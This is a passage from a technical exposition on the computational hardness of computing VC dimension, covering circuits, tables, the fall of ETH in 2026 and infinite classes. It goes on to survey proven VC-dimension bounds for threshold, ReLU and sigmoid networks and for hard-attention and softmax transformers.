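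Approximating h is also hard. Elchanan Mossel and Christopher Umans proved in 2002 that estimating it to within any factor below 2 is hard for the third level of the polynomial hierarchy. At a factor of about 2 the problem is in a lower class, AM, in which a checker who flips coins questions an all-powerful prover who may lie. The factor of 2 comes from the Sauer–Shelah lemma. The prover names k points, the checker picks a labelling of them at random, and the prover must present a classifier that produces it. If the class shatters the points, an honest prover always succeeds. If h is less than k/2, then by the lemma the class can produce at most half of the 2ᵏ labellings, so the prover fails at least half the time and a few repetitions are likely to expose the false claim. Mossel and Umans also showed that the problem remains AM-hard, and therefore at least as hard as every problem in NP,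 even for a factor of n^(1−ε) on inputs of size n.

### When the class is a table

Computing the VC dimension is easier if the whole class is given as a table, with a row for each classifier and a column for each input. The class below has six classifiers on the inputs 1 to 4.

| Classifier | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | no | no | no | no |
| B | yes | no | no | no |
| C | yes | yes | no | no |
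| D | yes | yes | yes | no |
| E | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| F | no | no | yes | yes |

Classifiers A to E are thresholds and together have VC dimension 1. Adding F raises it to 2, because on inputs 1 and 3, A gives no–no, B gives yes–no, D gives yes–yes, and F gives the missing no–yes. Three inputs can't be shattered, because that takes at least eight classifiers and the table has six. In general, the VC dimension h is at most log₂ of the number of classifiers.

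A brute-force search therefore has to try only sets of up to log₂ n inputs in a table of size n. Nathan Linial, Yishay Mansour and Ronald Rivest observed in 1991 that this takes n^O(log n) time, which is more than any polynomial but far less than exponential. This is still too slow for tables of ordinary size. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 classifiers, the VC dimension is at most 9, and there are about 2.7 × 10²¹ sets of nine inputs. At a billion sets per second, trying them all would take about 84,000 years.

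The VC dimension is easier to compute from a table than from a circuit because two of the three searches become fast. Given a set of k inputs, there are at most n labellings to look for, and one pass through the rows finds them. Only the search for the set remains, and writing the set down takes about (log n)² bits, log n for each of up to log n inputs. In 1996, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis defined a complexity class, LOGNP, for problems with such short answers and proved that finding the VC dimension of a table is complete for it. LOGNP lies between P and NP, and most theorists believe that it equals neither. The table problem is also very unlikely to be NP-hard, because if it were, brute force would solve every problem in NP in n^O(log n) time.

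Checking whether h is at least 5 by trying every set of five inputs takes roughly n⁵ steps, and for a general threshold k the exponent grows with k. An algorithm that ran in f(k)·n^c steps, where c is a constant and f is any computable function, would be far better. Problems with such an algorithm are called fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT. Rod Downey, Patricia Evans and Michael Fellows proved that the VC dimension problem is complete for the class W[1], which makes it as hard, in this sense, as finding a clique, a set of k nodes in a graph that all link to one another. If FPT and W[1] differ, as is generally assumed, no such algorithm exists for the VC dimension.

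Foucaud, Mc Inerney and colleagues (2025) show in *The Parameterized Complexity of Computing the VC-Dimension* that algorithms can exploit the structure of some tables. Suppose no classifier outputs yes on more than D inputs. Some classifier must output yes on every point of a shattered set, so the set lies inside the yes-inputs of a single row. Checking all subsets of each row's yes-inputs takes 2^D times a polynomial in the size of the table, which is practical when D is 20, even for a very large table. If instead only a few classifiers output yes on each input, the paper gives an algorithm that finds a shattered set at most one point smaller than the largest. Another fast algorithm handles tables whose pattern of yeses is close to a tree. Two other standard measures of structure, hypertree-width and transversal number, do not help.

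The VC dimension, h, can be much easier to compute on real data than in the worst case. *Practical Computation of Graph VC-Dimension*, by Coudert, Csikós and colleagues (2024), treats each node of a graph as a classifier that outputs yes on itself and its neighbours. The paper proves that finding h remains W[1]-hard for such classes, but its exact algorithm took 35 minutes to find that h was 8 for an internet map of 1.7 million nodes and 11 million links. Across all the paper's graphs, h ranged from 3 to 8.

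Their algorithm grows shattered sets one point at a time and abandons most of them early. To extend a shattered set of s points to one of m points, each of the 2ˢ labellings must come from at least 2^(m−s) classifiers, one for every way of labelling the new points. In the small table above, only A gives no–no on inputs 1 and 3, and extending that pair to a shattered triple would take two such classifiers, so no shattered triple contains it. This pruning isn't guaranteed to help, and in the worst case the running time still grows like the number of nodes to the power h.

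### Why even a rough answer is hard

An estimate within a constant factor of h would often be enough, since h determines the number of examples needed only up to a constant factor. If h is not zero, always answering 1 is off by at most a factor of log₂ n. Manurangsi (2022), in *Improved Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension via (Unbalanced) Biclique*, gave evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm does much better.

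Manurangsi's proof starts from a graph whose nodes are split into a left and a right side, with links only between the sides. A biclique is a set of left nodes and a set of right nodes with every possible link between them. He turns the left nodes into inputs and the right nodes into classifiers. If a classifier has no link to an input, it outputs "no" on that input. If there is a link, a coin flip decides the output.

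If the graph contains a biclique of t left and 2ᵗ right nodes, that part of the table consists of coin flips, and its rows almost certainly shatter half of the t inputs. For t = 10, there are 1,024 random rows and only 32 labellings of any five inputs, so the chance that a labelling is missing is below one in a trillion. If the graph contains no such biclique, h is less than 2t. Otherwise the class would shatter some 2t inputs, and 2ᵗ of its classifiers would output yes on the first t while producing every labelling of the other t. Those classifiers and the first t inputs would form such a biclique. An algorithm that estimates h can therefore tell graphs with a large biclique from graphs that have only much smaller ones, though the ratio between the two biclique sizes may shrink by a factor of 4 when it is measured through h.

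Manurangsi and Rubinstein (2017) start from 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas whose clauses contain at most three variables each. Their reduction turns a formula with N variables into a table of size about 2^√N. If the formula is satisfiable, the table has a shattered set of 2r points, where r is about √N/log N. If not, the VC dimension is only slightly above r. Half of the 2r points encode a setting of the variables, in blocks of about √N variables, and the other half select which parts of the formula to test. Shattering 2r points takes 2²ʳ classifiers, so each can use a different random test, and a bad setting has almost no chance of passing them all.

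Brute force on a table of size n = 2^√N takes about n^(log n) = 2ᴺ steps, the same as trying every setting of the N variables in a 3-SAT problem. A much faster way to estimate the VC dimension h would therefore also be a much faster way to solve 3-SAT.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

That argument yields a lower bound only if 3-SAT itself is slow to solve. The usual assumption was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Trying every setting takes 2ᴺ steps, and Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, mentions a 1985 algorithm that needs only about 1.618ᴺ. Under ETH, such improvements cannot lower the base past some constant greater than 1. Under a stronger version, Gap-ETH, it also takes exponential time to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every setting violates at least a fixed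 share of the clauses.

Both hypotheses are false. In October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently found algorithms for 3-SAT whose running time is 2 to a power that grows more slowly than N. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives each exponent as a constant times N log log N/√(log N). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) records that an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both companies checked their results in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. The speed-up is purely theoretical. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the OpenAI algorithm does an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

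If the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false, a theorem of the form "if ETH holds, no fast algorithm finds h" is still true but rules out nothing. A false ETH would not by itself give a fast algorithm for h. The reductions turn formulas into tables, so they show that a fast algorithm for tables would give one for formulas, not the reverse.

Much of what the theorems ruled out can still be ruled out under a weaker assumption. Within days, Manurangsi revised *Almost-Polynomial Ratio Almost-ETH-Hardness of Approximating Densest k-Subgraph*, a 2016 paper on a graph problem, to assume only that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(N^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above 0. The new algorithms are much slower than that. Brunner and colleagues proved this assumption equivalent to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990, and gave a rule for transferring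 old lower bounds to it. If a reduction turns a formula of size s into a problem whose size parameter p is about s^b, and takes at most 2^(s^α) steps for some α below 1, then SH rules out solving the problem in 2^(p^(1/b−ε)) steps.

Brunner and colleagues do not apply the rule to the VC dimension, but it can be applied to the 2017 reduction. There, the logarithm of the table size is about √N, so b = ½, and the reduction takes about 2^√N steps. SH then rules out an algorithm that runs in n^((log n)^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε, even one that only estimates h to within a factor just below 2. This is almost as strong as the original theorem, which had n^((log n)^(1−o(1))), where o(1) shrinks to zero. Because the reduction uses random choices, the argument must assume SH for randomised algorithms, just as the original needed a randomised ETH.

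The 2022 proof can be adapted too, by letting the parameter that sets the table's size grow like a small power of N. It then shows that, under randomised SH, no polynomial-time algorithm estimates the VC dimension h to within a factor of (log n)^(1−ε). The original result, under Gap-ETH, ruled out every factor that grows more slowly than log n.

One lower bound does not carry over in this way. Foucaud and colleagues used ETH to show that, for a table with v inputs, no algorithm does essentially better than trying all 2ᵛ sets of inputs. Their reduction starts from colouring a graph with three colours and writes out a table whose size is exponential in the number of graph nodes. Writing it takes longer than the transfer rule permits, so whether any algorithm can do essentially better is an open question again.

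Manurangsi also derived hardness without ETH, from the planted clique conjecture. This concerns a random graph on N nodes where each pair is linked with probability ½, and where someone may have added all the missing links among a secret group of N^δ nodes, for some fixed δ above 0. The conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell whether this has happened. The hidden group gives a biclique with about N^δ nodes on each side, whereas an untouched random graph has only bicliques of about log N nodes a side. Even N^δ right nodes are too few for the reduction to h, which needs 2ᵗ of them for a t several times larger than log N. Manurangsi therefore replaces single right nodes with groups of ℓ, and links a group to a left node only if every member had that link. The biclique then has N^(δℓ) groups on its right side, which is enough for a suitable constant ℓ.

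The conjecture still has strong support. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, from September 2026, reports that decades of effort have produced no polynomial-time algorithm for cliques much smaller than √N, and cites proofs that several broad families of algorithms fail there. The new 3-SAT algorithms do not obviously help, because the number of clauses needed to encode the search for a clique grows polynomially with the graph. A stronger version, the "strongish" planted clique hypothesis, rules out even algorithms that take N^o(log N) time, where the exponent grows more slowly than log N. Fewer results support it, but the sharpest bounds on estimating h now depend on it.

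W[1]-completeness also does not depend on ETH. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, explains that ETH implies that FPT and W[1] differ, but nobody has shown the converse, so FPT and W[1] could still differ even if ETH is false.

| Result | Assumption | Since October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Circuits: no fast algorithm, even for a rough estimate | P ≠ NP | Unaffected |
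| Tables: no polynomial-time algorithm for the exact value | P ≠ LOGNP | Unaffected |
| Tables: no f(k)·n^c algorithm for deciding whether h ≥ k | FPT ≠ W[1] | Unaffected |
| Tables: no polynomial-time estimate within a constant factor | Planted clique | Unaffected |
| Tables: no n^o(log n)-time estimate within a constant factor, and no polynomial-time estimate within a factor growing more slowly than log n | Strongish planted clique | Unaffected |
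| Tables: no estimate within a factor just below 2 much faster than brute force | Randomised ETH | Premise false; nearly the same bound follows from randomised SH |
| Tables: no polynomial-time estimate within a factor growing more slowly than log n | ETH (slightly weaker form) or Gap-ETH | Premise false; randomised SH gives a factor of (log n)^(1−ε) |
| Tables with v inputs: no 2^o(v) algorithm | ETH | Premise false; open |

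SH might also be refuted, and Brunner and colleagues list weaker hypotheses to use if it is. Bartlmae (2026) had almost finished *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* when the refutations appeared, and argues that such reductions are still useful because a faster algorithm for the target problem would give a faster algorithm for a hard version of 3-SAT. An algorithm for the VC dimension that beat the transferred bound would solve 3-SAT in roughly 2^(N^(1−ε/2)) steps, a much larger advance than October's.

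### Infinite classes

Circuits and tables describe finite classes, so a computer with unlimited time can always find h. For infinite classes, even unlimited time may not be enough. For example, we can use any computer program to define a class of classifiers on the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The class has a classifier for each finite set F of numbers, which outputs yes on x if x is in F and the program is still running after x steps. We can compute the label by running the program for x steps.

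If the program never stops, the class contains a classifier for every finite set of numbers, so h is infinite. If it stops at step s, the classifiers can output yes only for the s numbers below s, so h = s. A procedure that decided whether h is finite would therefore decide whether an arbitrary program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. A class is learnable exactly when h is finite, so no procedure can decide learnability either.

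The logician Wesley Calvert proved that, for a broad family of classes with computable descriptions, the problem of deciding whether the VC dimension is finite is complete for the third level of the arithmetical hierarchy. This hierarchy classifies problems by how many times their definitions alternate between "there is" and "for every" over infinite domains. So even a machine that could decide whether any given program stops could not solve this problem in general.

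For classes defined by polynomial inequalities, which include boxes, balls and linear classifiers, there is a general way to decide whether h is at least k. Alfred Tarski found a procedure that decides the truth of any statement built from polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers with "there is" and "for every", and "h is at least k" is such a statement for these classes. For linear classifiers on 10 features and k = 12, the statement has 45,176 unknowns, made up of 120 coordinates for the 12 points and 11 parameters for each of the 4,096 labellings. That is far too many for Tarski's method in practice, whereas Radon's theorem gives the answer in a few lines.

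Tarski's theorem does not cover sigmoid networks, whose units apply the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), because the exponential is not a polynomial. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie showed in 1996 that a decision procedure for statements with exponentials exists if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true.

### Hard in general, but not necessarily for one family

The hardness theorems apply to procedures that must work for every class they might receive. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026) points out that hardness for arbitrary tables has no bearing on whether a structured family has an exact formula. It makes this point about the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes that the best learner makes in the worst case when examples arrive one at a time. That dimension is also hard to compute from a table, but the paper finds its exact value for intervals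 and unions of intervals.

Boxes illustrate the same point for h. On a grid of 100 values for each of 10 features, there are about 10³⁷ boxes and 10²⁰ inputs, so the table of which boxes contain which inputs is far too large to write out or search. But the short proof in the last section shows that h is 20. For any single class, h is a fixed number, so some program can print it instantly. Finding out which number to print takes a proof, and theorems about running time do not measure how hard that proof is to find.

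A sigmoid network with 1,000 weights stored in 32 bits each is a circuit of the kind Schaefer studied, with the weights as the code of the classifier. It can represent at most 2³²⁰⁰⁰ classifiers, so its VC dimension h is at most 32,000. Schaefer's theorem makes it very unlikely that a fast algorithm can find h for every circuit. But circuits that compute sigmoid networks are a small, special subset, and the theorem leaves open whether their VC dimension has a simple formula. We lack a result for these networks like Radon's theorem, which is used to prove the exact upper bound on h for linear classifiers.

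## How much is known about neural networks and transformers?

A neural network consists of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and an adjustable constant, and applies a fixed function, called the activation, to the total. The units sit in layers, each fed by earlier layers, and the sign of the last unit's total gives the yes/no label. A network with a single unit is a linear classifier, so its VC dimension h is d + 1. For almost every larger network, nobody knows the exact value, only upper and lower limits, and the gap between them depends mainly on the activation.

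These limits depend on the number of parameters W, layers L and units U. The running example is a network with 10 features, three layers of 100 units, and one output unit, where every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. Its layers have 1,100, 10,100, 10,100 and 101 parameters, so W = 21,401, L = 4 and U = 301.

### Counting sign patterns

As with decision trees, the upper bounds come from counting the labellings that a class can produce. The standard method fixes the n inputs and varies the W weights, so the network's output on each input is a function of the weights. Each setting of the weights gives one labelling, which is the pattern of signs of these n functions.

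If the functions were polynomials, a theorem that Hugh Warren proved in 1968 would be enough. In a slightly improved form, it limits n polynomials of degree at most D in W variables, with n at least W, to

2(2enD/W)^W

different sign patterns. In one variable the reason is familiar. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, so its sign can change at most D times. In more variables, the zeros form surfaces that cut the space of weights into pieces, and low-degree surfaces can cut it into only so many. The count grows like a power of n, so for large n it falls short of the 2ⁿ labellings that shattering requires.

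For linear classifiers with 10 features, the method gives an upper bound of 52 on the VC dimension, whereas the true value, by Radon's theorem, is 11. Such a classifier has 11 parameters and its output is a polynomial of degree 1 in them, so the bound is the largest n for which 2ⁿ ≤ 2(2en/11)¹¹.

Most modern networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. The output of such a network is a piecewise polynomial in the weights, rather than a single polynomial. For example, take a network with one input x, two ReLU units with weights w₁ and w₂, and an output that adds the two units' values after multiplying them by w₃ and w₄. For a positive x, the output is (w₁w₃ + w₂w₄)x if w₁ and w₂ are both positive, w₁w₃x if only w₁ is, w₂w₄x if only w₂ is, and 0 if neither is.

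In 1995, Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum used this fact to show that h is at most of order W² for networks with piecewise polynomial activations. Bartlett, Maiorov and Meir (1998), in *Almost Linear VC-Dimension Bounds for Piecewise Polynomial Networks*, applied the count one layer at a time and showed that h grows only like W log W when the number of layers is fixed. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) sharpened the argument in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*.

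The argument for ReLU networks goes layer by layer. On each example, the total of each first-layer unit is a linear function of that layer's weights. Warren's theorem limits the number of sign patterns these totals can have, and each pattern determines which units are on for which examples. The patterns divide the space of weights into regions. Within a region, every first-layer output is either zero or a linear function of the weights, so the totals in layer 2 are polynomials of degree at most 2. Their sign patterns divide each region into smaller ones, in which the totals in layer 3 have degree at most 3, and so on. In each final region, the network's output on each example is a single polynomial of degree at most L, so applying Warren's theorem once more bounds the number of labellings.

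Let kᵢ be the number of units in layer i, and Wᵢ the number of parameters in layers 1 to i. Multiplying the counts for all the layers, comparing the product with 2ⁿ and taking logarithms gives

n ≤ L + the sum over layers of Wᵢ · log₂(2e·n·i·kᵢ/Wᵢ).

The left side grows in proportion to n and the right side only logarithmically, so the inequality fails once n is large enough. For the example network it fails when n is just above 742,000, so h is at most about 742,000, or roughly 35 times the number of parameters. In general, this upper limit is of order WL log W.

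Parameters nearer the input also add more to the sum. A weight in the first layer affects the totals in all four layers, so it enters all four counts, while an output weight enters only one. Bartlett and colleagues point out that moving parameters towards the input therefore raises the limit, even if W and L stay the same. For the example network, the Wᵢ add up to 55,001.

Threshold units, which output 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise, avoid this repetition. Their outputs are constant within a region, so the totals in the next layer depend only on that layer's own weights. Each weight is therefore counted only once, and the limit is of order W log U, which does not depend on depth. For the example network, the limit falls to 303,000. Thomas Cover found the same order by other means in 1968, as did Eric Baum and David Haussler in 1989.

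With smoother activations, such as the squared ReLU, the degree can double at every layer. The logarithm turns that growth into another factor of L, so the upper limit becomes of order WL² + WL log W. The effect is modest in a network with only four layers, and squared ReLUs raise the limit for the example from 742,000 to about 850,000. Another limit, of order WU, is smaller for deep, narrow networks.

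*On rates of convergence for sample average approximations without smoothness* (2026) quotes a cruder bound that covers nearly any architecture. If a program computes the label from the input and W parameters in t arithmetic and comparison steps, h is at most 4W(t + 2). The example network takes about 42,500 steps, so its bound is 3.6 billion, nearly 5,000 times the layer-by-layer limit.

### Storing labels in the digits of a weight

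Wolfgang Maass showed in 1994 that some threshold networks with W weights have a VC dimension of order W log W, which settles the order for that activation. ReLU networks can reach a higher order because they can extract many labels from a single weight.

Suppose 10,000 points are divided into 1,000 groups of ten. For any labelling, we store the ten labels of each group as the binary digits of one weight, so that yes, no, yes, yes and so on becomes 0.1011…. Each input has 1,010 features, all 0 except two. One marks the point's group, and the first layer uses it to select that group's weight. The other marks the point's position within the group. The remaining layers extract the digits one by one, and the network outputs the digit at the marked position. We can produce any labelling by changing only the 1,000 stored weights, so the network shatters all 10,000 points.

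This network needs 1,322 parameters and 53 layers, according to the formula of Bartlett and colleagues. They improved on earlier versions by extracting several digits at a time. Reading r digits at once takes 2ʳ parallel groups of five units, each testing whether the number lies in a particular short interval. Reading five digits at a time reduces the network to 13 layers but increases the number of parameters to 2,090. Choosing r to suit W and L gives a lower bound on the VC dimension of order WL log(W/L).

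This lower bound nearly matches the upper bound of order WL log W, and the two differ in order only if there are almost as many layers as parameters. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that reading digits cannot give a larger one, because a ReLU network with L layers and W parameters can tell odd from even only among whole numbers of up to about L log(W/L) binary digits, whatever its weights.

### Why exponentials are harder

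Older networks often used sigmoid units, which apply the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)). An exponential does not match a polynomial on any interval, so the space of weights cannot be divided into regions where a sigmoid network is polynomial, and Warren's theorem does not apply. Bounding the VC dimension then requires some other limit on the number of pieces, and for many smooth functions there is none. Networks with sine units have infinite VC dimension, as with the one-parameter class sin(ωx). In 1992, Eduardo Sontag found that even a smooth, always increasing activation much like the sigmoid can give an infinite VC dimension.

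A sum of k exponential terms with different growth rates has at most k − 1 zeros, whereas a sine has infinitely many. Askold Khovanskii extended this result to systems of equations that mix polynomials and exponentials in many variables. He bounded the number of connected pieces that the solutions can form, and the bound contains the factor 2^(q(q−1)/2), where q is the number of exponentials.

Macintyre and Sontag proved in 1993 that sigmoid networks have a finite VC dimension, using model theory, the branch of logic that studies which sets a formula can define. *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure Has Finite Sample Complexity* (2026) applies the same kind of reasoning to a wide range of architectures. The result requires any set of real numbers definable from the network's operations to be a finite collection of points and intervals, which rules out the sine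 function. These proofs show that the VC dimension is finite but don't give a number for it.

Karpinski and Macintyre (1997), in *Polynomial Bounds for VC Dimension of Sigmoidal and General Pfaffian Neural Networks*, gave the first reasonable upper limit on h for sigmoidal networks. They describe each unit by two small equations. One sets a new variable t equal to the unit's total, and the other, z(1 + e^(−t)) = 1, makes z the unit's output. Counting the pieces involves up to W examples at once, because up to W surfaces can meet in a space of W dimensions. That makes q about UW, so Khovanskii's factor has an exponent of about (UW)²/2. The resulting upper limit on h is about (UW)². Since a network can have nearly as many units as parameters, this limit grows like W⁴ in the worst case. For the example network, the limit is 41 trillion.

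Koiran and Sontag (1995), in *Neural Networks with Quadratic VC Dimension*, showed that some sigmoid networks with W weights have a VC dimension of at least order W². A sigmoid unit behaves almost like a threshold when its weights are very large and almost linearly when they are very small. Sigmoid networks can therefore imitate networks that mix threshold and linear units, which can reach order W² if they are deep enough.

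| Activation | Some networks reach at least the order of | No network exceeds the order of | Upper limit for the example network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | W log W | W log W | 303,000 |
| ReLU | WL log(W/L) | WL log W | 742,000 |
| Piecewise polynomial, such as squared ReLU | WL log(W/L) | WL² + WL log W, or WU if smaller | 850,000 |
| Sigmoid | W² | (UW)², at worst W⁴ | 41 trillion |
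| Sine | infinite | no limit | infinite |

The gap between the upper and lower limits on h for sigmoid networks comes from one factor in Khovanskii's theorem, 2^(q(q−1)/2). Karpinski and Macintyre strongly suspected that this factor could be reduced to about q^q, which would lower the upper limit to roughly W² log W, close to the lower limit. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) still lists the old order as the general upper limit.

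The gap closes for two-layer sigmoid networks whose inputs are whole numbers from a limited range. Setting u = e^(−w) turns e^(−wx) into u^x, so the exponentials become polynomials in the new variables. Warren's theorem then applies again, and the largest VC dimension is of order W up to logarithmic factors.

### Transformers with hard attention

Current language models use the transformer architecture. A transformer takes a sequence of T tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. It passes these lists through L blocks, each made of an attention step followed by a small feed-forward network that acts on every position separately.

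For each position, the attention step computes a score for that position and every earlier one. It multiplies numbers computed from the current position (the query) by numbers computed from the position being scored (the key). The softmax function turns the scores s₁, s₂, … into weights, where the weight for position j is e^(sⱼ) divided by the sum of all the e^(sₖ). The current position then receives the weighted average of the numbers held at the scored positions. A block usually does this several times in parallel, in separate attention heads.

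A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so W does not grow with T. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) proved in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* that h does grow with T, though slowly. For transformers with hard attention, where each position attends only to the highest-scoring position, h is at most of order LW log(TW), and some transformers reach order LW log(TW/L).

The upper bound extends the counting argument for ReLU networks. Hard attention is a switch set by the signs of the differences between scores. Within a region of weights where earlier switches are fixed, those differences are polynomials in the weights, so Warren's theorem bounds the number of sign patterns. Once the highest-scoring positions are fixed, attention copies the values at those positions, or averages them if there is a tie, so the output is still a polynomial in the weights.

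For a single head and a sequence of 1,000 tokens, there are about 167 million comparisons. The limit on h depends on this number only through its base-2 logarithm, which is about 27. Doubling the sequence length T multiplies the number of comparisons by eight but adds only 3 to the logarithm, so the limit depends on T only through log T.

To prove the lower bound, Yang and colleagues use the sequence as a lookup table. With T = 5, the first four positions are numbered 0 to 3 and hold the binary patterns 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the last position holds the query. Suppose the six labels to be stored are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1. Split into pairs, they are 10, 11 and 01, which are the patterns at positions 2, 3 and 1, so the network can store all six labels as the digits of a single weight, 0.231.

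The first block turns this weight into r = 2.31 and gives position t the score 2rt − t². The score is largest at the whole number nearest to r, so attention selects position 2 and reads the requested digit of 10. The feed-forward part subtracts 2 and multiplies by 10 to get 3.1. The second block selects position 3, and the third selects position 1. The input specifies which of the three lookups counts. For a general T, the stored number is in base 2T, which is 10 here. Each stored weight encodes about log₂ T labels for each of L lookups.

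With 1,000 stored weights, ten blocks and T = 1,025, the construction shatters 100,000 points. Each weight must hold ten addresses of about 11 bits, or about 110 bits. The rest of the lower bound, the WL log(W/L) term, comes from the ReLU networks inside the blocks.

The theorem describes a simplified transformer, with hard attention instead of softmax and no layer normalisation, the step that rescales the numbers at each position to a standard mean and spread. It assumes exact real-number arithmetic and weights of any size. Guarantees that cap the size of the weights are a separate line of work. The points in the lookup construction are specially chosen lists of real numbers, not sequences of words. The upper limit is also larger for gated units, which multiply one number by the ReLU of another. With these units, the degree grows exponentially with depth, and the limit becomes of order WL²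 log T, up to other logarithmic factors.

Language models usually write many tokens, feeding each one back in as input. Yang and colleagues also cover this case. If a hard-attention transformer writes T′ intermediate tokens before its answer, and the training data include all of them, the number of examples needed for a true error of ε is of order WL log((T + T′)W)/ε, up to a factor of log(1/ε). This number again grows only logarithmically with the length of the reasoning.

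### Transformers with softmax

Softmax raises the same difficulty with exponentials. With two positions scored s₁ and s₂, it gives the first a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−(s₁−s₂))), which is the sigmoid of the difference in scores. Softmax transformers therefore contain sigmoid units, and Yang and colleagues state that their method does not extend to these transformers.

Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* that, for a fixed architecture with the usual softmax, ReLU and layer normalisation, h grows at most like T⁴. They first split the problem according to which ReLUs are on, which adds only a term of order T. They then introduce new variables to remove the divisions and square roots, and apply Khovanskii's theorem. Each head computes an exponential for every pair of positions, so the number of exponentials, q, is of order T², and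 the exponent q(q−1)/2 in Khovanskii's bound is of order T⁴.

The constant in front of T⁴ depends on the architecture and can be very large. For a model with 7 billion parameters, 32 blocks, 32 heads per block and T = 4,096, the leading term in the proof is about 10⁴⁰.

The lower limit on the VC dimension is of order T. The proof uses T strings of zeros and ones, containing 1, 2, and so on up to T ones. The transformer counts the ones and looks up the label for that count in its position codes, the lists of numbers that mark each token's place in the sequence. Only the position codes change from one labelling to another, while the weights stay the same.

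The upper and lower limits do not quite describe the same class, because the proof of the upper limit needs the number of adjustable parameters to stay fixed as T grows, whereas the construction for the lower limit adjusts one code for each of the T positions. If the codes count as parameters, the method used for the upper limit gives T⁶. If the codes are fixed in advance, the order-T construction no longer applies. The lookup construction for hard attention still does, at least without layer normalisation, because softmax gives nearly all its weight to the highest score once the scores are multiplied by a large enough number. With fixed codes, these results imply that h for softmax transformers grows at a rate somewhere between log T and T⁴.

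Even an upper limit this loose can prove that a model is unable to compute certain functions. For example, some functions of a string depend only on how often each symbol occurs. Strings of length T over six symbols have about T⁵/120 possible combinations of counts, and the class of all such functions shatters a set containing one string for each combination. Since T⁵ grows faster than the T⁴ upper limit, Dooley and colleagues conclude that no transformer architecture of fixed size can compute all of these functions on long inputs.

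*Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers* (He, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) bounds the number of blocks a softmax transformer needs to approximate, to within ε, any function of d inputs that changes at a limited rate. On the order of ε^(−d) blocks are enough. An upper bound on the transformer's VC dimension, based on its number of operations and parameters, implies that at least on the order of ε^(−d/4) are necessary. For d = 8 and ε = 0.1, these bounds are a hundred million blocks and a hundred blocks, up to constants.

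### What a real machine can store

In the last section, counting the possible settings of a sigmoid network's 1,000 weights of 32 bits limited its h to 32,000. For any model with W parameters of b bits each, the same count gives

h ≤ bW.

A model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters has a VC dimension of at most 112 billion. Storing each parameter in 4 bits lowers this bound to 28 billion.

The argument does not depend on the architecture, so it covers softmax, layer normalisation, gated units and sequences of any length. It also covers rounding inside the computation, which the real-number theorems leave out. Dooley and colleagues argue that rounding gives practical transformers little extra power, since language models keep most of their accuracy when engineers reduce the precision of their weights after training.

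For large models, the counting limit is also the smallest available. With 32 blocks and T = 4,096, the expression LW log₂(TW) for the 7-billion-parameter model is about 10 trillion before any constant factor, some 90 times the counting limit. For the example network, 16-bit storage gives a counting limit of 342,416, compared with upper bounds of 742,000 for ReLUs and 41 trillion for sigmoids.

The same restriction applies to the constructions behind the lower limits. They store far more labels than they have weights by using many digits of each weight, and a 16-bit weight can hold at most 16 labels. The lookup transformer with 1,000 stored weights needs about 110 bits per weight to shatter its 100,000 points.

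### One network or every network

The upper bounds hold for every network of a given size and activation, but each lower bound holds for one network designed to reach it. "ReLU networks have VC dimension of order WL log W" therefore describes the largest VC dimension achievable with W parameters in L layers. The VC dimension of a particular network of that size may be smaller.

The constructions that reach the lower bounds differ from the networks people train. In the ReLU construction, 1,000 of the 1,322 parameters feed a single unit in the first layer. In the lookup transformer, nearly all the parameters are in the first block, where they store the labels, and the later blocks do the same simple arithmetic on a few numbers. Standard networks spread their parameters over wide layers, and these proofs don't show how close to the limit such networks come.

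For the example network, h is at least 101. The output unit is a linear classifier on the 100 numbers it receives from the last hidden layer. With suitable weights in the earlier layers, 101 inputs give 101 lists of numbers that do not all lie on one flat surface, and a linear classifier can label such a set in every possible way. With 16-bit ReLU units, h is at most 342,416. A cleverer construction could raise the lower limit, but an exact value would need a proof about this particular arrangement of layers. The counting method can't give an exact value, because it overshoots by a factor of almost five even for a single unit.

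The same reasoning applies to a transformer that outputs yes or no by applying a linear classifier to a final list of 4,096 numbers. If its weights can be set so that 4,097 inputs give lists that do not all lie on one hyperplane, h is at least 4,097. If the transformer has 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each, the upper limit on h is about 27 million times this lower limit.

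## What does the VC bound say about modern learners?

For a large transformer, the proven lower and upper limits on the VC dimension h can differ by a factor of millions. Whether a better value would be of any use depends on the number of training examples, n. Apart from the δ term, which is tiny for large n, Vapnik's bound on the generalisation gap depends only on the ratio of n to h:

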